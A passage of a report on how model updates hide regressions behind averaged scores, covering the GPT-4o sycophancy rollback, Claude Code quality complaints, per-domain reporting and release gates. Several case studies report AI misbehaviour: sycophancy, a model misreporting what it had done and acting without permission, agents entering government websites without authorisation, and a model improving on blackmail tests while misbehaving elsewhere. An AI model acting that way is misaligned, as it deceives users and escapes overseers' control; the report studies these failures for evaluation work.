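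No score measured sycophancy, so the fault was missing from the results rather than hidden by gains elsewhere, and separating the results by domain would not have revealed it. The A/B test may even have favoured the fault. OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward in training. If users like a model that agrees with them, a more sycophantic model will tend to do well on both the test and the reward.

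OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the release. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its reviews and to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when an A/B test looked good. It would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of small updates in future.

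The account describes the decision with unusual openness but gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much more sycophantic the model became, or how much the new reward contributed compared with the other changes.

### Claude Code: a worse product with the same models

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool built on its Claude models, complained that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that their descriptions varied widely, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product. None of the changes involved fine-tuning, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. The models themselves were not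 to blame, as the software developer Willison (2026) commented.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

The third change comes closest to being a case where good test results hid a drop. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so Anthropic released the new prompt with the model.

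While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic does not name that evaluation or say how many questions it had, and the 3% could mean percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. Checking many evaluations for a drop also makes a false alarm more likely, although the fact that both models got worse is some evidence against one. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it combined the results of the first tests. An average could have hidden a small drop, but Anthropic found no regressions in those tests, so they more likely didn't measure whatever the instruction damaged.

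Anthropic knew about the loss before it made the first change. Users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, a lower reasoning setting made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this worthwhile. But users said they would rather get better answers by default and choose the faster setting for simple tasks.

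The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model therefore no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour would never trigger the bug.

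Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An average over all users can hide a problem much as an average over domains can. Comparing resumed sessions with new ones might have revealed the bug's effect sooner, but someone would have had to suspect that resuming a session mattered.

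Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also more gradually introduce any changes that could make the models less intelligent, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: two specific tests and a cancelled release

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help.

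According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The gain in capability and the second regression may have the same cause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent model will finish more tasks and so score higher on tests of task completion, but it will also be more likely to carry on when it should have stopped to ask. A test that checks only whether the task was done can count carrying on as success too.

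The decision fits the promise that OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they did not usually block a release directly, but in 2026 a decline in honesty helped to stop one. OpenAI probably also had reasons for caution beyond the two results. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and had in some cases entered government websites without authorisation.

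The size of the two regressions is unclear. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the Journal's report did not name the evaluations. Without the scores, outsiders can't check whether the declines were larger than noise or how much the model had gained elsewhere. News reports differ on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies to specific tests in general, because they protect users only if somebody runs them and is willing to act on a bad result, and here OpenAI did both voluntarily.

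A specific test can matter even when nothing has got worse, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI's term for a level that calls for stricter precautions. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and slowed the release. In an average over capability tests, the same result would have counted as an improvement.

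OpenAI later reported that the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the total could hide a rise in one kind of misbehaviour, such as acting without permission.

### What a test by domain could have shown

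| Case | What looked good | What got worse | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | averages on all three benchmarks | 56 of 900 questions | repeated answers to each question |
| GPT-4o | fixed tests and user ratings | sycophancy | a sycophancy test |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | weeks of internal tests | coding quality | a broader set of tests |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | code reviews and automated tests | sessions resumed after a break | a test that resumes an idle session |
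| GPT-6.1 Astra | long tasks and writing | honesty and asking permission | the two tests that OpenAI ran |

Only the first row clearly shows gains cancelling losses within an average. For GPT-4o and for the deleted reasoning in Claude Code, a developer could have published every existing result separately and still missed the problem. Somebody had to think of a new test before the release. That was easier for GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI researchers were already studying, than for the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after an hour's break.

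A separate result doesn't help much if the developer decides that something else matters more. OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and Anthropic accepted a measured loss of intelligence in exchange for speed. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had results for the relevant behaviours and gave them more weight than the gain in capability.

These cases can't show how often updates cause hidden losses. GPT-4o and Claude Code have very many users, and the faults were obvious enough for many of them to complain. If an update made a model worse only at medical questions in Romanian, say, far fewer people would notice, and the developer could easily mistake their complaints for ordinary variation.

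## How should results be reported so that a drop shows?

A report can show a drop without being long. It needs a row for each domain, with the reference model's score next to the new model's, and enough detail for readers to judge whether a drop is real and whether it affects them.

### A model report

The table below extends the invented example of a model fine-tuned on mathematics. The scores in the first five domains are the same as before, but the tests now differ in size, and a sixth test consists of conversations with users in crisis. "Lost" and "gained" count the negative and positive flips. The 95% margins on the change are calculated from these counts.

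| Domain | Questions | Before | After | Change | Margin | Lost | Gained | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 | 50 | 70 | +20 | ±4.6 | 30 | 130 | 40% |
| Coding | 400 | 55 | 63 | +8 | ±4.5 | 28 | 60 | 20% |
| Science | 600 | 60 | 65 | +5 | ±3.6 | 45 | 75 | 15% |
| Instruction following | 500 | 78 | 80 | +2 | ±4.1 | 50 | 60 | 15% |
| Law | 400 | 72 | 57 | −15 | ±4.7 | 80 | 20 | 9% |
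| Users in crisis | 50 | 90 | 84 | −6 | ±10.2 | 5 | 2 | 1% |

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change, equal weights | +2.3 |
| Average change, weighted by share of requests | +9.2 |
| Largest fall | law, −15 |
| Domains that fell | 2 of 6 (one by more than its margin) |
| Questions lost and gained | 238 and 347 of 2,450 |

The changes by domain show the fall in law, which both averages hide. The number of questions and the margin matter most in the last row, where the result is compatible with anything from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the developer needs a larger test. In instruction following, the flip counts show that despite the small overall gain, the model got 50 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

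Counting the domains where scores fell helps distinguish one deep drop from a general decline. A model that gained 19 points in mathematics and lost one point in each of the other five domains would also have an average gain of 2.3 points, but its developer would have a different problem. Reporting the weights shows why the two averages differ so much and lets readers with a different mix of work calculate their own.

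*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about whether models reflect the views of different groups of people, proposes a similar minimum standard. Researchers should report group sizes and uncertainty alongside the aggregate score, and explain how they obtained the model's answers. That explanation also matters after fine-tuning, because a change in answer format can look like a loss of knowledge.

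### Alternatives to the average

A report can give several other measures alongside an average or instead of it. In the formulas below, $R'_d$ is the new score in domain $d$, $\Delta_d$ is the change in that score, $w_d$ is the domain's share of requests, and $D$ is the number of domains.

| Measure | Formula | In the invented report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group score | $\min_d R'_d$ | 57, up from 50 | can rise while a domain gets much worse |
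| Largest fall | $\min_d \Delta_d$ | −15 | depends on one domain, and grows with the number tested |
| Low percentile (here the 25th) | $k$-th lowest $\Delta_d$, with $k=\lceil 0.25D\rceil$ | −6 | ignores how far the domains below it fell |
| Use-weighted mean | $\sum_d w_d\Delta_d$ | +9.2 | rare but dangerous requests hardly count |
| Win rate | share of domains with $\Delta_d>0$ | 4 of 6 | ignores the size of gains and losses |

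The first row shows why a worst-group score is a poor way to detect regressions. Mathematics had the lowest score before fine-tuning and law has the lowest afterwards, so the worst-group score rises by 7 points even though law fell by 15. Reporting the largest fall in any domain avoids this problem, but random variation tends to make that figure look bad even when the model hasn't changed. If a developer retests an unchanged model in 14 domains, each with a margin of error of ±5 points, the largest apparent fall will be about 4 points on average.

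The percentile would still be −6 if the law score had fallen by 60 points instead of 15. Win rates also don't measure the size of a change, including those based on how often a judge prefers the new model's answer to the old one's. For example, a slightly better summary counts as one win and a dangerous medical error as one loss.

### From chest X-rays to worst-group scores

Before large language models were in wide use, medical researchers had found that an overall score can hide a model's poor results on one group of patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its overall score was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but it scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who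 didn't. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall score mostly reflected the cases with drains, because they made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set.

The labels in the dataset did not separate the two groups. A radiologist noticed the pattern by looking through the model's mistakes, then labelled the drains by hand.

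In the same year, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) helped make the worst group a standard target for training as well as evaluation. A model's average score can be far higher than its score on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives results for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs commonly used to test whether a model recognises blond hair. The table compares ordinary training with JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples that the first model got wrong. In the middle rows, the group weights can move away from equality in whatever direction lowers the model's score most.

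| Accuracy on CelebA | Ordinary training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Groups weighted by size in the training data | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| Groups weighted equally | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Weights moved slightly | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| Weights moved a long way | 57.8% | 81.5% |
| Worst group only | 44.9% | 79.7% |

Only the first row favours ordinary training, and it is the row that most resembles a single accuracy score.

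*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) applied the idea to updates. In an experiment close to specialised fine-tuning, it trained an image classifier on 40% of the data, trained a successor on the same data plus all the remaining examples from one group, and measured negative flips in each group.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) questions averages over unfamiliar data. Models that do better on data like their training set usually do better on unfamiliar data too, which many researchers took as a sign that better models don't rely on misleading shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,800 chest X-ray models. Across 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system the models had not seen, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86. The team then searched for X-rays on which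 the pattern reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were more accurate on familiar data therefore tended to be less accurate on about three quarters of the new images.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset to reverse the usual positive correlation, so its size doesn't show how many patients a better model would harm. But they checked the correlation on models kept out of the search, and random subsets still showed a positive correlation. The effect also varies by dataset, and in a set of drawings the largest such subset held only 6% of the images.

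### Two detectors with the same average

*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of a worst-group score. It compares systems that judge whether illustrated posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, are false. The paper's own system, EGMD, had almost the same average accuracy as an earlier one, DAMMFND.

| Domain | DAMMFND | EGMD |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 88.46% | 92.75% |
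| Health | 88.89% | 91.38% |
| Military | 86.96% | 94.74% |
| Science | 94.12% | 96.43% |
| Politics | 93.94% | 90.38% |
| Disasters | 93.18% | 89.66% |
| Education | 93.55% | 95.35% |
| Society | 90.76% | 90.80% |
| Entertainment | 95.41% | 91.28% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 91.58% | 91.63% |
| **Weakest domain** | 86.96% | 89.66% |

EGMD and DAMMFND differ by 0.05 points overall, but EGMD's weakest domain is 2.70 points better than DAMMFND's. Feng and colleagues reasonably conclude that similar averages can hide different risks. However, the weakest-domain comparison sets EGMD's score on disasters against DAMMFND's on military news. It doesn't show that EGMD is about 3.5 to 4 points worse in politics, disasters and entertainment, which makes DAMMFND the better choice for checking celebrity rumours.

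The gap of 2.70 points may also be due to chance. The whole dataset has only 339 military items and 236 science items, and the test uses only some of them. EGMD's 94.74% on military news matches 36 correct answers out of 38, and the 97.37% of a third system, MMDFND, matches 37 out of 38. If the test is that small, MMDFND leads EGMD by a single item. MMDFND averages 88.65% overall but only 75.00% on science.

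Feng and colleagues also measure how evenly a system's errors fall across domains. Their disparity score adds up how far each domain's rates of false alarms and missed fakes depart from the overall rates, so a lower score means more even errors. EGMD scores 0.54 and DAMMFND 0.93. An older system, MRML, scores 0.56, almost as good as EGMD, but its accuracy is only 71.72%. MRML scores well because it is about equally bad in every domain, so reports need to give accuracy alongside the disparity score.

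### What the laboratories publish

Some of the largest developers already report regressions by category, at least for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on eight kinds of disallowed content and marks statistically significant changes with an asterisk. The company's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions added to ChatGPT in August, uses similar categories and identifies significant drops in the text. The scores below are percentages of acceptable answers.

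| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source* | *May card* | *May card* | *August card* | *August card* |
| Violent crime | 92.5 | 93.4 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 92.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 90.4 | 82.7 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 88.4 | 87.8 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
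| Gore | 86.7 | 70.3* | 82.7 | 76.5* |
| Sexual content | 85.7 | 80.6* | 97.0 | 91.4* |
| Sexual content about minors | 84.5 | 81.0 | 93.9 | 92.2 |

In both cards, OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to the old one except on gore and sexual content, because the other changes were not significant. Six of the eight scores fell each time. OpenAI counts a 7.7-point fall on hate as comparable, but not a 5.1-point fall on sexual content, and the tables don't give the question counts that would explain this. Every extremism score in the two cards is a multiple of 1/53, so that test probably has 53 questions, which is too few to show that the models are comparable. The fall from 100% to 94.3% would be a difference of three questions.

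The August card also reports a significant fall on simulated conversations about self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, alongside large gains in health and factual accuracy. OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users and will investigate the difference. Publishing both results lets readers see that the simulated conversations and the user trials conflict.

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate in the May card but 100% in the August card, because tests and scoring methods change. Comparing Sol's 98.2% with the May score would suggest a gain of about 15 points, but the August card shows a drop of about two points from GPT-5.5 Instant to Sol.

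Reporting a separate score for each category also makes it easier to find out why one fell. In its card for the larger GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a significant fall on hate, from 94.3% to 86.8%. It traced the fall to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow, so the lower score did not mean the model had become more hateful. With only an average over categories, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

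Other developers' reports vary in detail:

- For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's system card showed coding gains alongside a steep loss in retrieving details from very long texts. According to All Things How, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 87.6%, while a retrieval score at one million tokens fell from 78.3% to 32.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, suggests that the earlier model did so well by using a very large amount of reasoning, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support.
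- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts a regression in its opening summary, describing alignment risk as very low but "higher than for previous Sonnet models".
- Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives the change from the previous model in each safety category, such as −0.33% for questions about images, but not the two scores. Readers also have to know whether each row counts violations or good answers before they can tell a gain from a loss.

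Reports include margins of error less often than scores. For one science benchmark, Anthropic gives standard errors of 3.5 to 5 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and its competitors, so each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 to 10 points.

Research papers often report the average in the abstract and leave the losses to a later table. The abstract of Ni and colleagues' paper on written skills, for example, gives only the average gain. Only the full results show that a ready-made skill lowered GPT-5.5's reading-comprehension score from 65.1% to 51.2%.

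No one seems to have systematically counted how often developers publish results by domain. The closest work is *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which examined 5,079 published MMLU-Pro results and found that only 104 came with the minimum information needed to reproduce them. It did not count how many included scores for each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reports are less detailed than outside reports on six of seven kinds of social impact, including differences in performance between groups.

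Such a count could use the method of *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). For most evaluations in that study, two analysts independently judged whether a developer's report met each item of a standard, then settled disagreements with the help of a third. For domain results, the items could be the columns of the model report above.

### Objections to reporting by domain

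Testing more domains produces more false alarms and gives critics more bad results to quote. Statistical corrections can limit the false alarms if developers state how many domains they tested. Selective quotation is harder to prevent, but averages can be selective too, because a developer with 20 benchmarks can choose which ones to include. If developers commit to a list of domains before testing and publish the result for each one, readers can at least see when someone has quoted only the worst or the best.

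The choice of domains is also somewhat arbitrary, which is a more serious problem. Nobody would have listed "collapsed lung without a drain" as a category before the radiologist noticed it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter in medicine often don't match the patient information developers have. A label such as "law" may likewise combine questions a model answers easily with others it can no longer answer.

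Software can search for hidden groups by clustering similar cases, with mixed success. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the lung X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the known groups in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because networks learn to ignore details that seem irrelevant to their task. Clusters based on a network's internal activity can therefore miss the detail that causes the errors.

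It is better to publish the result for every question, so that other people can group the questions differently. If questions are private or dangerous, a developer can withhold their text and publish an identifier, a broad description and the two models' results for each one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues for leaderboards that let users set their own priorities instead of accepting one ranking.

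Small groups give noisy results, but leaving them out would hide the rare cases that often matter most. Even a small group can reveal a large difference. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a significant difference even though the test set had just 38 subtle fractures. Reports should give the number of cases and the margin of error for each group, and researchers should collect more cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

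People who must choose a model do eventually need a single decision, which is different from needing a single number. A rule can require a higher average and also set a limit on the fall in any domain. Those who still want one score have to decide how much evenness is worth, and the decision can determine the winner. Feng and colleagues combine accuracy with their disparity score as follows:

$$\mathrm{PFS} = \theta\cdot\text{accuracy} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-2\cdot\text{disparity}}$$

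Feng and colleagues set θ to 0.8, which ranks MMDFND (88.65% accuracy) above MRML (71.72%). With θ at 0.6, MRML would rank higher. They acknowledge that the score depends on such preferences and base their conclusions mainly on the separate figures.

Finally, developers can train a model specifically to raise the scores in a published breakdown. Anthropic's experience with blackmail tests shows that a model can improve on the tested cases while misbehaving elsewhere. Publication adds pressure to improve the public scores, but secrecy wouldn't prevent the problem because developers see the breakdown anyway. Developers can publish the scores while keeping the questions private, or let an outside group hold some of the questions. They can also write new questions for each release, if they run the reference model on those too.

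## Which checks before release would catch or prevent a drop?

Reporting scores by domain lets other people see a drop after a model is released. To stop a drop before release, a developer has to decide in advance how much loss to accept in each domain and keep to that limit when the results arrive. Software engineers call this check a release gate, because a new version is released only if it passes. The gate normally relies on a regression test, a fixed set of questions that the developer reruns after every change.

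### Building the test

Before fine-tuning, the developer saves the reference model and its answers to every question, along with the prompts, settings and scoring program, so that only the model differs in the later comparison. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) also proposes fixing the domains, scores and allowed losses at this stage. Its procedure keeps the old model in service whenever the new one fails the check.

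The test should cover domains people use the model for every day and domains where a rare mistake would do serious harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact suite of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically after any change to the model version, prompt templates or search ranking, and after major changes to the documents the system searches. Prompt changes should trigger the tests because one added line made Claude Code worse.

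Each question needs several runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for companies that deploy AI agents, calls for three to five, with results always broken down by scenario. It counts a case as passed only if every run succeeds, which makes unreliability easy to see. A model that succeeds on 95% of runs has a 77% chance of passing five in a row, compared with 59% for a model that succeeds on 90%.

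The developer then sets an allowed loss for each domain and decides who may override a failure. That person should not be on the team that trained the model and should give a written reason. The developers of the Tamil model Agaram, by contrast, waived a failed item themselves. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* lets a formal review retire outdated test cases, but forbids dropping a failing case so that a version passes.

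### What should count as a pass?

Suppose the developer allows a loss of ε points in a domain. The test gives an estimated change d with a standard error s, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. There are three ways to apply the limit:

| Rule | Release if | Harmful releases, 1 domain | Harmful releases, 32 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≥ −ε | 41.2% | 40.9% |
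| No detected harm | d + 1.645s ≥ −ε | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | d − 1.645s ≥ −ε | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule blocks a model only if testing shows that its score fell by more than the allowed limit, so a small, noisy test makes release easier. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way when its system cards called statistically insignificant falls "comparable". Non-inferiority testing, which comes from drug trials, instead requires the developer to show that any loss is smaller than the limit.

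Zhang, Wu and Qian give an example in which a score's true drop is 20 points, the largest allowed drop is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule would release the model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

The percentages in the table come from the simulation, which used exact versions of the tests with 512 questions per domain. One domain had fallen by 2.2 points against a limit of 2, and any others had improved. The 99.7% looks more alarming than it is, because the model was only 0.2 points over the limit. But with 32 domains, the no-detected-harm rule would still release a model about half the time when it had fallen by 4.6 points. The rule gets more lenient as domains are added because it corrects for the number of tests, which makes harm harder to prove.

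The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction, because a model must pass in every domain. If a model has dropped too far in one domain, its chance of passing there is at most 5%, no matter how many other domains the developer tests.

Here is the rule applied to the invented model report, with limits a developer might have chosen. The lower bound is the estimated change minus 1.645 standard errors.

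| Domain | Change | Lower bound | Allowed loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +20 | +16.1 | 0 | pass |
| Coding | +8 | +4.2 | 2 | pass |
| Science | +5 | +2.0 | 2 | pass |
| Instruction following | +2 | −1.4 | 2 | pass |
| Law | −15 | −18.9 | 5 | fail |
| Users in crisis | −6 | −14.6 | 1 | fail |

The law score has clearly fallen, so the developer has to repair the model or restrict its use. The crisis test is too small to show whether performance fell, so the developer should first read the five lost cases and collect more test cases.

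### A two-point limit on a real model

A release check that allows a loss of up to 2 points on the "other reasoning" average would pass the "thinking" model that Huan and colleagues trained by SFT on mathematics, because that average rose by 15.1 points. Applying the same limit to each benchmark would fail the model, because it lost 7.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.8 on HeadQA.

These are point estimates, and they aren't equally reliable. Huan and colleagues averaged LiveCodeBench over three runs but ran HeadQA once. If LiveCodeBench had 500 problems and a fifth of the results flipped, the 95% margin would be about 3.9 points, and the programming loss would exceed the limit even at the low end of that range. For HeadQA, even 2,000 questions would leave a margin of 2 points, so the true loss could be from 0.8 to 4.8 points. Neither margin includes variation between training runs.

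The RL-trained model improved on all twelve benchmarks, so it would pass a check based on point estimates alone. It might still fail a non-inferiority test, because its instruction-following score rose by only 0.8 points on just over 500 prompts. If training flipped a fifth of those results, the lower confidence bound on the change would be about −2.5 points.

### The price of a strict gate

A model whose accuracy hasn't changed can fail a non-inferiority test if the test has too few questions. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing a 2-point limit in one domain, a developer needs about 3,100 questions, again assuming that a fifth of the results flip. A 5-point limit takes about 500. For an 80% chance of passing in all of ten independent domains, the developer needs about 6,700 questions per domain for the 2-point limit and 1,100 for the 5-point limit.

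Zhang, Wu and Qian had this problem when they tested their gate on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They trained the networks further and applied the gate with a 3-point limit for each digit. In one version of the experiment, the further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the gate rejected every candidate. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, their cautious formula allows for an error of about 40 points, so practically no model could have passed. They have not yet shown that the gate can approve a useful update to a language model.

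Trying many checkpoints against the same release test makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by chance. In one simulation, all 100 candidates had dropped slightly more than the allowed limit, and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer can also use separate questions to pick one checkpoint, then run the release test only on that one.

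Losses small enough to pass a check can also add up over several updates. Five updates that each lose 2 points can all pass, yet leave the model 10 points worse. Comparing each update with a fixed reference model, as well as with the latest version, would show the total loss.

There is little evidence on how well release gates work in everyday use. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The gate stopped a version that handled citations badly, and the team never had to withdraw a version that passed. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many versions the team would have withdrawn without the gate.

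A better way to test a gate is to damage a system on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this to a system for handling support tickets, using 60 cases from each of two datasets. Removing key safety instructions from the prompt cut the share of cases that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate caught it both times. The gate also caught a subtler change that lowered policy compliance by only 2 points on one dataset, or about one case in 60, so it will probably stop some harmless changes too.

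### Finding domains that nobody listed

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) examines updates to models that other software depends on, using handwritten test prompts aimed at anticipated failures. Programmers can measure how much of an ordinary program their tests cover, but the paper describes an equivalent measure for language models as an open problem. It also acknowledges that its pass marks were based on intuition.

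Software can help find groups of questions on which a model does badly. *CASPER* (2026) automates the choice of slices, which are groups of related questions on which a model does uniformly well or uniformly badly. It argues that single questions are too fine a unit for regression testing and the whole suite is too coarse.

A developer can look for groups that have no name yet by running the original and fine-tuned models on a large mixed pool of questions, having a program cluster similar questions into groups, and ranking the groups by losses minus gains. The worst of several hundred groups will look bad by chance alone, so the developer has to test both models on new questions of the same kind before believing the result. Clustering can still miss a group, as it did with the bone X-rays.

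Logs of real use are a second source. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, when an agent fails in service, experts remove sensitive details and turn the failure into a repeatable test case, which stays in the suite permanently after developers fix the fault. This catches failures that return, but only if someone noticed them the first time. Replaying a random sample of ordinary requests through both models, with users' permission, would also find wrong answers that nobody reported.

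Open-ended testing by experts can find faults that nobody has thought to measure, though there seems to be little published evidence on how many it catches. Testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI trusted the A/B test over them. A developer in that position could collect the conversations that bothered the testers, run the old model on the same prompts, and have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

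### Checks during training

A capability-preservation check tests for losses during training, while the developer can still stop the run or change the data. A gate at the end of training can only reject a finished model. The simplest check is to run a small test suite from outside the training domain on every checkpoint. Losses can build up slowly, as they did in one of Hu and colleagues' runs. If the developer uses this suite to choose the checkpoint, the final gate needs different questions.

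A short trial run can give a warning even earlier. *TuneAhead* (2026), a system for predicting how well fine-tuning will go, trains for a small number of steps and measures how far the score drops on one fixed out-of-domain task. The paper reports that this early drop is surprisingly predictive of later over-specialisation. But results on one task can be a poor guide to the others, so a developer worried about law and coding would need to test both during the trial run.

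Drift from the reference model is easier to monitor, because comparing two models' probabilities doesn't require correct answers. But the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't hold for every training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) studied a method that makes random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that score well. Old-task accuracy fell as divergence grew with that method, but was unrelated to divergence with a common RL algorithm.

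A sudden rise in drift is therefore a good reason to run the full suite early, but the suite is still needed when drift is low. A single drift figure is also an average. Measuring drift separately on law prompts, coding prompts and so on takes little extra work and shows which domains to check.

### Predicting the change before training

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, they tried to predict which subjects would change most, using the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal activity.

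They put two worked solutions from the training data into the prompt and recorded which 100 features changed most. This works as a cheap imitation of fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 were also among the 100 that changed most when they really fine-tuned the model. Next they gave the model five worked examples from a subject such as law, and measured how strongly those examples affected the same 100 features:

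$$\mathrm{STS}(\text{subject}) = \text{average over questions of}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }100}\bigl(h_j^{\text{with examples}}-h_j^{\text{without}}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of feature $j$. A high score predicts a large change in that subject.

The correlation between this score and the actual size of the change was above 0.75 for all three models. For Qwen it was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health conversations.

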